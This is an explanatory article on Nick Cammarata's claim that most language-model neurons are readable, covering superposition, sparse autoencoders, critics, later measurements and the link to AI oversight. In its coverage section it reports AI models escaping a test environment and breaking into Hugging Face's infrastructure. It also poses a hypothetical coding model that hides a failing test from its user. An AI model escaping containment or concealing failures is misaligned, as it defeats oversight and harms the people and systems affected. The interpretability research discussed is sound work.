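# What Readable Neurons Would Mean for Sparse Autoencoders and AI Oversight

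## Neurons, superposition and Cammarata's claim

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its output by working out what each of its parts does. The most obvious parts are the neurons, the small units that do much of the network's arithmetic. But for several years most researchers in the field have treated neurons as a poor place to start, because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. They have instead trained extra models, chiefly sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to separate the network's internal activity into cleaner pieces that they can study.

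Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the case against neurons while at OpenAI. In October 2026 he reversed his position, arguing that most neurons in modern networks have one main function and that people can read them directly. If he is right, researchers may not need SAEs for much of their current work, and checking a model for harmful goals may be easier than the field thought. Whether either consequence follows depends on exactly what he claimed about neurons.

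### What a neuron does

Large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Each MLP layer contains thousands of hidden units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a single number, its activation.

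Most recent open models use neurons with a gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe SwiGLU, the version in Llama and Qwen models. Each neuron has three weight vectors, all as long as the residual stream: a gate vector $w_{gate}$, an input vector $w_{in}$ (many people call it the up-projection) and an output vector $w_{out}$. If $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation, the activation is

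$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\times(w_{in}\cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream. Swish is the function $z \times \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. It is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative. So the gate value settles whether the neuron does anything much, and the input value settles how much and with which sign.

A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so on any text the neuron contributes a multiple of that vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's internal state to change its behaviour.

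In a made-up example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate vector stands for "the next word is probably a verb", and the input and output vectors both stand for the word *review*. When a verb is likely, the neuron adds more *review* if the residual stream already points towards *review*, and pushes the stream further away if it points away. When a verb is very unlikely, the neuron adds almost nothing.

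The example shows why a gated neuron has two sides, or poles. With the gate open, a strongly positive input value gives a strongly positive activation, and the neuron adds its output vector. A strongly negative input value gives a strongly negative activation, and the neuron subtracts it. (Swish dips a little below zero for weakly negative gate values, to about −0.28 at the lowest, so there are also some weaker activations with the signs reversed.)

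The two poles need not be about related things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out what each one responds to. At high activations the neuron behaves roughly like a plain product $gu$ of its gate value $g$ and its input value $u$, and

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

The positive pole therefore depends on the sum of the two reading vectors, $w_{in}+w_{gate}$, and the negative pole on their difference, $w_{in}-w_{gate}$. In practice, the sum and difference are nearly at right angles because $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$ are. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron as two features with opposite output vectors.

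*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes the token *John* when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this on its negative pole, by subtracting its output vector. The automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the texts that fire it would find password crackers and evangelists, with no obvious connection, and might well dismiss the neuron as noise.

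### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it appears to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) repeats the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If many neurons are like this, researchers can learn little about what the network is computing from seeing one of them fire.

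Superposition is the leading explanation. Anthropic (2022) set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition*: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. The idea rests on a fact about geometry. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions exactly at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Suppose the network gives each concept $i$ its own direction $v_i$ of length one, and represents the current text as a sum $x=\sum_i f_i v_i$, where $f_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present. Reading off concept $j$ with a dot product gives

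$$x\cdot v_j = f_j + \sum_{i\neq j} f_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference. The interference stays small if the directions are nearly at right angles and few concepts are present at once. So a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions can do well by overlapping concepts that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

Cammarata calls the result a knot. The network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher learns almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron. Researchers built SAEs to undo superposition. An SAE is a second model trained to recover the separate concepts from the overlapping activity.

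*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which people observe in neurons, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about its cause. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores one concept as "both neurons up" and another as "one up, one down". Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition, since there are no more concepts than neurons and the concepts don't interfere with each other. Cammarata relies on the same distinction when he accepts that neurons have looked polysemantic but disputes the cause.

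### The figures and their caveats

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, posted on 15 October 2026, is an informal essay that presents its argument as a working hypothesis. Its central figures come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that roughly 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for dense models and for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token to only some of their neurons), up to the trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

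The unit here is the pole, or one side of a neuron. If 90% of poles have a single job and the rest are spread randomly across neurons, about 81% of neurons would have a single job on each side, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. Someone counting whole neurons could therefore report much more polysemanticity from the same data.

Cammarata qualifies the 90% figure in a long note. The share depends on how weak an activation one counts, how deep the layer is, and what one is willing to call one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. One could say each neuron has one job or several. Cammarata thinks the choice matters little, and says he kept a number in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He would rather people took it as a rough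 indication of what kind of object a network is.

Tools can also make neurons look worse than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's firings seemed unrelated, but they occurred where the next word was "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though he says these samples are small.

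The caveat about weak activations has independent support. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what an MLP layer computes. They tested how well one could tell one unit's activating examples from another's. Neurons scored about as well as the trained features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. So "90% have one job" mostly describes neurons when they fire strongly. The percentage doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour depends on weaker activations. Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues also acknowledge exceptions, and the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), states that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

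For contrast, Cammarata cites two results from 2023. One is from an OpenAI project that he started, in which GPT-4 read examples of what activated each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation. The team then tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons passed. The same post on superposition reports that 5,203 of 307,000 neurons had an explanation that captured more than half the variance. The other result is from Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

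| | Model | Who or what explained | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | GPT-4, in short explanations | explanation captures over half the variance in activation | about 1.7% of neurons |
| Anthropic, 2023 | one-layer transformer | a rater | rubric from 0 to 14 | median neuron scores 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | AI agents with newer tools | number of jobs per pole | about 90% have one |

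The rise from 2% to 90% in the table doesn't by itself show progress, because every column changes from row to row. DeepTech深科技, a Chinese technology outlet, rightly warns against comparing the percentages directly in its account of the essay, *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). The change in yardstick probably matters most. By the 2026 count, a neuron that fires on the Titanic and on related voyages has one main job. It would still fail the 2023 test if a short description of it predicted its word-by-word activations badly.

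Estimates of the share of readable neurons vary widely. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong summary of Anthropic's 2022 work, reports that when the company changed the activation function in some of its language models, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. Even 35% is about twenty times OpenAI's 1.7%, though Anthropic's looser test must account for part of the gap. The summary adds that the change may have made some other features harder to find.

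The essay also offers better evidence from a blind test, which DeepTech深科技 describes. One AI agent studies a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. A second agent sees only the explanation and writes new texts that should fire the neuron, along with near misses that should not. The team ran this test on 200 randomly drawn neurons. For the explanations of positive activations that the team could properly evaluate, 76% of the new texts fired the neuron strongly, against 11% of the near misses. Empty explanations would be hard-pressed to produce that result, but the explanations may still be incomplete, because a neuron could pass even if it had a second, unrelated function that its explanation missed. Nobody outside Goodfire had checked the 90% figure itself by late November, when *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to do so.

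### Recursive generalization

Cammarata has another explanation for why so many neurons respond to odd collections of things, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron learns one pattern, then related patterns, then patterns related to those. His main example from language models is a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and over time came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks polysemantic if you compare only "iy" with "do it yourself", but "diy" shows how the two are related.

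The technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, relays an example with more branches. A neuron starts by responding to fields of yellow rapeseed. One branch extends to yellow things in general, another to round things, and a third to creatures in flower fields, such as dogs. The neuron ends up responding to broccoli.

Superposition and recursive generalization both predict neurons with a mix of triggers, but they differ on how those triggers are related. Under superposition, the triggers share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so a researcher should find no chain of links between them except by chance. Under recursive generalization, a chain of links connects them, and the network followed it during training.

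People could make up a story like "rapeseed to broccoli by way of a dog" for almost any pair of objects, and an AI agent could probably do it faster, so a chain that someone reconstructs afterwards from a finished neuron is weak evidence. Saved copies of the network from different points in training are much better evidence, since they show whether "diy" arrived before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow over training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He first described the idea in a 2021 paper on image-and-text models, before he had been able to watch this happen.

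### The image models

His case against superposition is most detailed for InceptionV1, the model where much of the original evidence came from. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he now thinks he misread it. The neuron, number 4e:55, detects a V shape, pointed and widening outwards. Cat faces have it and so do the fronts of cars. So, by 高's account, do fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels push the neuron the other way. (InceptionV1 has no gates, so the two poles of its neurons are opposite ends of a single scale.)

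Researchers misread such neurons partly because they studied them with feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as much as possible. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the algorithm took the shortcut of filling its pictures with whiskers and fur, and people concluded that they were looking at an animal neuron. Cammarata's team retuned the method to stay closer to how real images activate the neuron, and examined what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it.

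A second example mattered more to the theory. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as though the network were storing "car" in a spare combination of unrelated units. *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition. On the new reading, as 高 reports it, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars as well as dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network reads out the combination that was supposed to store the car, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with this structure.

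Rereading two examples could only remove evidence, but the retraining experiments test the hypothesis more directly. InceptionV1's last layer was notorious for having almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata trained networks of the same size on the same data but with more modern designs, and reports that 99 to 100% of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the modern network as ConvNeXt, whose design includes residual connections. If a shortage of neurons had made InceptionV1's last layer hard to interpret, the last layers of the modern networks should have been about as hard to interpret. He concludes that the deep layers of the old architecture trained badly. He also retrained the original design, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them spread into neighbouring territory.

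DeepTech深科技 describes an experiment in which Cammarata deliberately made neurons scarce by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. Neurons in that layer had each detected curves at a particular angle. With only ten neurons, he found detectors for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, and no random mixtures. He saw the same pattern across a 300-fold range of network sizes. A small network has one car neuron, while a large one has many, for different kinds of car.

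This is the best argument in the essay, since superposition is supposed to appear exactly when neurons run short. But it has a gap, because concepts can overlap with little interference when they rarely appear together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Even a believer in superposition might therefore expect little of it in a layer of curve detectors. Language is full of rare, specific things, such as surnames, chemical compounds and minor football clubs, and the pressure to overlap should be strongest for these. The image experiments greatly weaken the historical evidence for superposition, but they do less to undermine the hypothesis as it applies to large language models.

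Superposition could also be real but occur outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is near its capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs the compression far more. She also points to work by Goodfire that split a model's MLP layers into working parts and found fewer parts than neurons. On her view, Cammarata would be right about neurons, but the residual stream, the vector that all of them read from and write to, would still hold overlapping concepts.

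## What Cammarata and his critics said was at stake

On its own, the finding that most neurons have one job would interest mainly the people who study neurons. Cammarata's essay reached a far larger audience because he and his readers tied it to a bigger hope, that people might come to understand AI systems well enough to oversee them. It takes five steps to get there:

1. Most neurons have one main job. (Cammarata's essay)
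2. Researchers can therefore study a network directly, without first training a second model to untangle it. (Cammarata's essay)
3. AI agents can then label the network's parts and test the labels, at a scale that people could never manage. (Cammarata's essay)
4. Interpretability may therefore mature early enough to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. (Cammarata, as a hope)
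5. People could then check whether a model is pursuing harmful goals. (mostly commentators)

### How the steps connect

Cammarata argues that researchers should drop the second model because they no longer need it. They adopted SAEs because they believed that networks were knotted, and he grants that if networks really were, there might be no alternative. He contrasts two ways of working. In the first, researchers do what he calls rapid normal science on the network itself, looking at its neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them and running experiments to test their explanations. In the second, they list the features they think the network must contain and design ever more sophisticated methods to extract them all, usually ignoring the original network. He writes that the field began with direct study and fell back on extraction when the neurons looked hopeless.

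This conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. Neurons belong to the MLP layers, and a transformer also has attention layers and a residual stream. Even Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, does not expect researchers to settle on a single tool. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects researchers to study the residual stream with a method that recovers small groups of related dimensions, and attention with one that splits up the model's weights. If he is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need some learned decomposition of the residual stream, which supplies the neurons' input.

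The main argument for using agents is that there are too many neurons for people to study. Qwen3-32B has 64 MLP layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. A person who spent ten minutes on each pole would need more than 250 working years. Agents can divide this work easily, because one agent can study a neuron without waiting for the results on any other. Goodfire's blind test, in which one agent described a neuron and another wrote texts to check the description, is a small version of the plan, and Tigges and colleagues call the approach "agentic neuron science". But Cammarata also wants agents to work out how neurons act together in circuits, and that work is much harder to divide.

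He is more tentative about alignment. In the essay, he writes that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than he had feared. He went a little further in an interview with MIT Technology Review for an article of 19 October titled "We were looking at it wrong". According to the news site Newsroom America, which summarised the article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he believes his message offers hope to an AI safety community short on optimism. This falls well short of a forecast. Whether interpretability matures in time also depends on how quickly companies build dangerous systems, which results about neurons cannot settle.

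The link between readable neurons and overseeing models is most explicit in the press coverage. MIT Technology Review described a debate over whether language models may be easier to understand, "and therefore to monitor and control", than researchers had believed. That inference requires at least two more assumptions: that a harmful goal would show up in the neurons in some recognisable form, and that somebody would be looking when it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is among those who object to this inference.

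### The October coverage

The essay's claim about oversight was timely. MIT Technology Review discussed it in the context of that summer's revelations that swarms of AI agents built by leading firms had broken out of containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies noticing. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes one case, which OpenAI disclosed in July. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, two of OpenAI's models escaped their sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

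Readable neurons sounded like a remedy because they would let a company look inside its agents when it can't tell from the outside what they are doing. But the OpenAI case suggests that the labels would have to be quite specific. The models were taking a hacking test, so neurons for exploits and stolen passwords would presumably have fired whether or not the models left the test environment. To raise the alarm, OpenAI's staff would have needed other evidence, such as signs that the models were treating their target as a real company's servers. That evidence might come from one neuron or from a pattern across many.

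Some of the coverage claimed more than the essay did. 高's article appeared a day after the essay, with a headline claiming that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. Cammarata's figure of 99 to 100% applies only to the last layer of a retrained image classifier, not to language models. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, credited the essay with arguing that people can precisely map how models "think". Most of Cammarata's evidence concerns what individual neurons respond to, and describing those responses well falls far short of precisely mapping how a model thinks.

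MIT Technology Review reported that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Such praise would be odd for just a better way of labelling neurons, so they probably expected most of the later steps to follow. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during his company's talks with Goodfire.

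All of this happened before outsiders had much to check. According to a second Newsroom America account, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), MIT Technology Review spoke to Cammarata only a day after the essay drew wide attention. Cammarata said then that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models. On 6 November, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts considered the findings unverified. Goodfire published the companion paper four days later.

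Cammarata acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. That is a large concession, because researchers could label every neuron correctly and still miss whatever the model does through combinations.

### Which steps the critics disputed

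Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata had offered little more than a hunch, and that the hard problems remained as hard as before. The first complaint is about the evidence that neurons have one job. It had some merit in October, when Cammarata was presenting a working hypothesis and had yet to publish the technical results on language models. It seems too harsh for the image models, though, since he retrained those networks with different designs and sizes and reported what changed. The second complaint would stand even if every figure in the essay were correct, because Potts doubts that readable neurons bring anyone closer to solving the problems that made networks hard to understand.

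Vincent Huang and Aryaman Arora similarly argued that Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, had already shown the same thing about neurons a year earlier, and that it had not been enough to explain complex behaviour. They thought Cammarata was roughly right about neurons, but that people were wrong to expect explanations of whole behaviours to follow.

This objection is harder to answer than a dispute over the 90% figure, because it would stand even if the figure were 100%. But one year is a short trial. Cammarata's hopes depend on agents running enormous numbers of experiments, and the agents of 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. If today's agents label millions of neurons and still can't explain how a model performs a complicated task, the precedent will be much stronger evidence.

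Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and still thinks superposition is real, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He mainly doubts that interpretability will now mature fast enough to help with alignment. Someone could accept most of what Cammarata reports about neurons and still agree with Nanda if they thought the field's main difficulty was something else, such as using many small facts about a model to predict what it will do.

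### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. He thinks Cammarata's post leaves the public with unrealistic ideas about the field. Cammarata's figure of 90% is at least 9,000 times larger, but the two men are counting different things, so neither is necessarily wrong.

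Cammarata counts neuron poles that respond mainly to one thing, such as the Titanic. Hilton is talking about the model's whole computation, from input to output. To understand that, researchers would also need to know why a neuron fired on a given input, which later parts of the network used its output, and what would have happened if it hadn't fired.

Counting connections shows how far apart the two measures can be. Leaving aside normalisation and the layers in between, two dot products determine how directly a neuron $i$ can influence a neuron $j$ in a later layer:

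$$w_{out}^{(i)}\cdot w_{gate}^{(j)} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{out}^{(i)}\cdot w_{in}^{(j)}$$

Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion such pairs of neurons. Even if researchers labelled every pole in the model and worked out what 100 million of these connections were for, they would have explained less than 0.01% of them.

Hilton did not derive his figure this way. The count is unfair to Cammarata because most of the connections are probably too weak to matter on any given text, but it is also too generous to him because it leaves out attention, which helps determine each neuron's input.

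Small errors can also build up from layer to layer. Imagine trying to predict the model's output from the labels alone. Say that at each layer the labels have a 90% chance of preserving everything that matters, that the chances are independent, and that one failure ruins the prediction. The chance of getting through all 64 layers is

$$0.9^{64}\approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12%. If the chance at each layer is 85%, the result is about 0.003%, which is below Hilton's 0.01%. Real networks are more forgiving than this, since many small errors make no difference to the output. Still, the arithmetic shows why descriptions that are quite good one at a time may explain very little when researchers have to chain them together.

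Cammarata offers his number only as a rough guide, and Hilton's is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model's inner workings they understand. Both men could defend their figures without disagreeing about any particular neuron.

They would still disagree about how much the labels are worth, which depends largely on how much combinations of neurons matter, a question Cammarata left open. Suppose a coding model finds that its program fails a test and hides the failure from the user. Neurons for failing tests, deleted text and the user's expectations might all fire, and all might be accurately labelled. The same neurons could fire in a model writing an honest bug report. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to know how the neurons were working together. Labelling the neurons gets researchers most of the way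 to understanding a model if few important behaviours are like this. If many are, researchers could label every neuron and remain much closer to Hilton's number than to Cammarata's.

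## What later tests of the claim found

Cammarata's essay gave only rough figures for language models, but in November 2026 three groups published more careful measurements. On 10 November, his own team released the companion paper, a close study of one model by Tigges and colleagues. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, published tests of what neurons add to a model's output. On 28 November, a group that posts as inneratom-ai published a comparison of 23 open models.

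The later tests examined three properties that neurons need if researchers are to work with them directly, and none repeated the audit behind Cammarata's 90%. Few neurons should matter at once, since nobody can follow a million of them. Each neuron should have few jobs, and a short description of those jobs should be good enough to predict its activations. The last property depends heavily on the first. Tigges and colleagues can describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones, so their descriptions explain much of the model's behavior only if strong activations produce most of it.

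### How few neurons matter at once

In its paper, Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. On every token, the team kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

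Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss was 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, and since $e^{-0.058}\approx 0.94$, the model now typically gives the right token about 6% less probability than before. That is a small drop for switching off more than nine-tenths of the neurons the router had selected.

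But a small average increase in loss can include large increases on a few tokens. The average would rise by the same 0.058 if the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest, and a rise of 5.8 makes the right token about 330 times less likely. Tigges and colleagues seem to have run into a problem like this, because part of their paper is about restoring the model's reasoning using "double-negative" activations. These are presumably the weak activations produced when the gate and input values are both negative, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would delete most of them. If the model needs them to reason, some weak activations matter more than we would expect from the 2.9%.

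inneratom-ai turned the experiment round. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep on each token. They tested 17 dense models and six mixture-of-experts models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four dense families, the larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

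The number of neurons rose all the same, because the larger models have so many more of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 MLP neurons and the largest about 1.33 million:

$$0.379\times 37{,}000\approx 14{,}000 \qquad\qquad 0.215\times 1{,}330{,}000\approx 286{,}000$$

The total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the share needed fell to 57% of its starting value, so the number needed grew about 20-fold. Each doubling of the total multiplied the number needed by about 1.8, compared with 2 if the share had stayed constant.

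The other dense families also show a rise, but a smaller one, partly because their models span a narrower range of sizes. The last column of the table adjusts for this by giving the rise per tenfold increase in parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | about 4.5× |
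| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | about 3.7× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | about 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | about 1.8× |

So the families differ even after the adjustment, and nobody should extrapolate from Gemma alone to the largest models.

At one label per second, a person would need 79 hours to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons active for a single token. AI agents read much faster, but they would still have to work out which of those neurons mattered to the question. The test is demanding, though, because the remaining neurons have to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict general text. A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour can ignore unrelated neurons, such as those that handle commas. inneratom-ai themselves credit Transluce with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both small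 and faithful to what the model does.

Cammarata could also accept both trends. On his account, a large network splits one car neuron into many neurons for particular kinds of car. Each of these should fire more rarely, which would lower the share of neurons active on a token. The network as a whole would also detect more about each token, which would raise the number active. A model in which 286,000 neurons each did one clear job would be clean in his sense, though there would still be a lot to read. The title *LLMs are not already clean* therefore claims more than a count of active neurons can establish. The group's planned labelling study would test Cammarata's claim more directly.

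Their recount of Goodfire's own model is a more direct criticism. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert alone and did not include it in the 7.8% of neurons they kept. Once inneratom-ai counted it, the share rose to about 18%, which is what one gets if the shared expert has 512 neurons in each layer and the model keeps all of them:

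$$\frac{320+512}{4096+512}\approx 18\%$$

This is a little harsh, since Goodfire never tried to prune the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest regardless of location, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. This is probably the fairest figure, and it comes to about 550 neurons per layer, compared with Goodfire's 320. The model is therefore less sparse than Goodfire reported, but still sparser than any of the Gemma models.

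The group also questioned why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so sorting the tokens beforehand accounted for much of the apparent selectivity in those models.

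A neuron might fire on any capitalised word but sit in an expert that receives only tokens from geography texts. Its strongest activations would then all be place names. The label "place names" would predict its activations perfectly well in normal use, because the neuron receives no other capitalised words. But the label would describe the router's choice as much as the neuron, and it could fail on unusual text that the router handled differently. inneratom-ai have not run this check on the model Goodfire tested. The result may not carry over, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

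### How many jobs each neuron has

A neuron can fire rarely and still respond to ten unrelated things. Counting them is hard because people disagree about what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by grouping a neuron's activations according to what the neuron does in the network, and they treat the topics of the texts as secondary.

The team starts with occasions on which the neuron fires. For each one, they trace backwards to find which earlier neurons drove the activation, and forwards to find which later neurons it affected. The neuron and these connected neurons form a subcircuit. A crude measure of one backward link is the earlier neuron's activation on that token times the dot product of its output vector with this neuron's gate vector. The team then clusters the subcircuits to group occasions on which the neuron played a similar role. Each cluster is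 a mode. If a neuron fired strongly on 500 passages and its connections were similar in 480 of them, those 480 would form one large mode, and the other 20 might form smaller modes.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming majority of the neuron's causal effect. Where several modes matter, there are only a few, and the team can tell them apart. This fits Cammarata's estimate but doesn't confirm the number, because he counted poles in Qwen3-32B and "most neurons" could mean anything over half. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions, which is a weaker claim than one meaning per neuron and leaves room for the polysemantic neurons they acknowledge.

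One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode. Recursive generalization could easily explain this because tornadoes are common on Colorado's eastern plains, so the neuron could have learned the state first and tornadoes later. Only copies of the model saved during training could show whether this happened.

The example also shows that ranking modes by their causal effect can hide rare ones, because the ranking depends on how often each mode occurs. Averaged over ordinary text, a rare Tornado mode contributes very little, and "Colorado" is a good summary of the neuron. But in a storm warning for Oklahoma, the Tornado mode might be the only one active. Missing it matters little for a general map of the model, although it matters more when looking for a behaviour that the model shows only in unusual circumstances.

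Any clustering method also has a setting, explicit or not, for how similar two things must be to go in the same group. If the setting is loose enough, every neuron has one mode. Goodfire's random-direction baselines help with this worry. A single neuron is one direction in the space of a layer's activations, and a researcher can choose another direction at random, which mixes the activations of thousands of neurons:

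$$r = \sum_i c_i\,a_i \qquad \text{with random weights } c_i$$

One can then analyse $r$ as though it were a neuron. If random directions also had one dominant mode, the method would find tidy groups in anything, and the neuron result would mean very little. If they split into many modes, or into none that made sense, the neurons would be special. This is quite a weak test, because it can show that neurons are better than arbitrary mixtures but not whether they are better than the features of a trained SAE, which are optimised to be easy to read.

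### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap study neurons' jobs by looking at what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most earlier work looked at what makes it fire. Their main difficulty is turning a neuron's output vector, a list of thousands of numbers, into words.

For this they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose that at layer $\ell$ someone nudges the residual stream slightly in some direction. The later layers carry the nudge forward, and it changes the final residual stream at that token and at the ones after it. For small nudges the change is roughly proportional, so a matrix of numbers, the Jacobian, can describe it. The J-lens averages this matrix over many starting positions $t$, all later positions $t'$ and 1,000 prompts:

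$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. The averaging is there to remove whatever is peculiar to a single prompt, leaving what a direction generally disposes the model to say. The model already has a matrix $W_U$ that turns its final residual stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Applied to a neuron, the lens therefore gives the scores

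$$W_U\,J_\ell\,w_{out}$$

and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the neuron pushes the model towards, either immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. That tends to produce nonsense in earlier layers.

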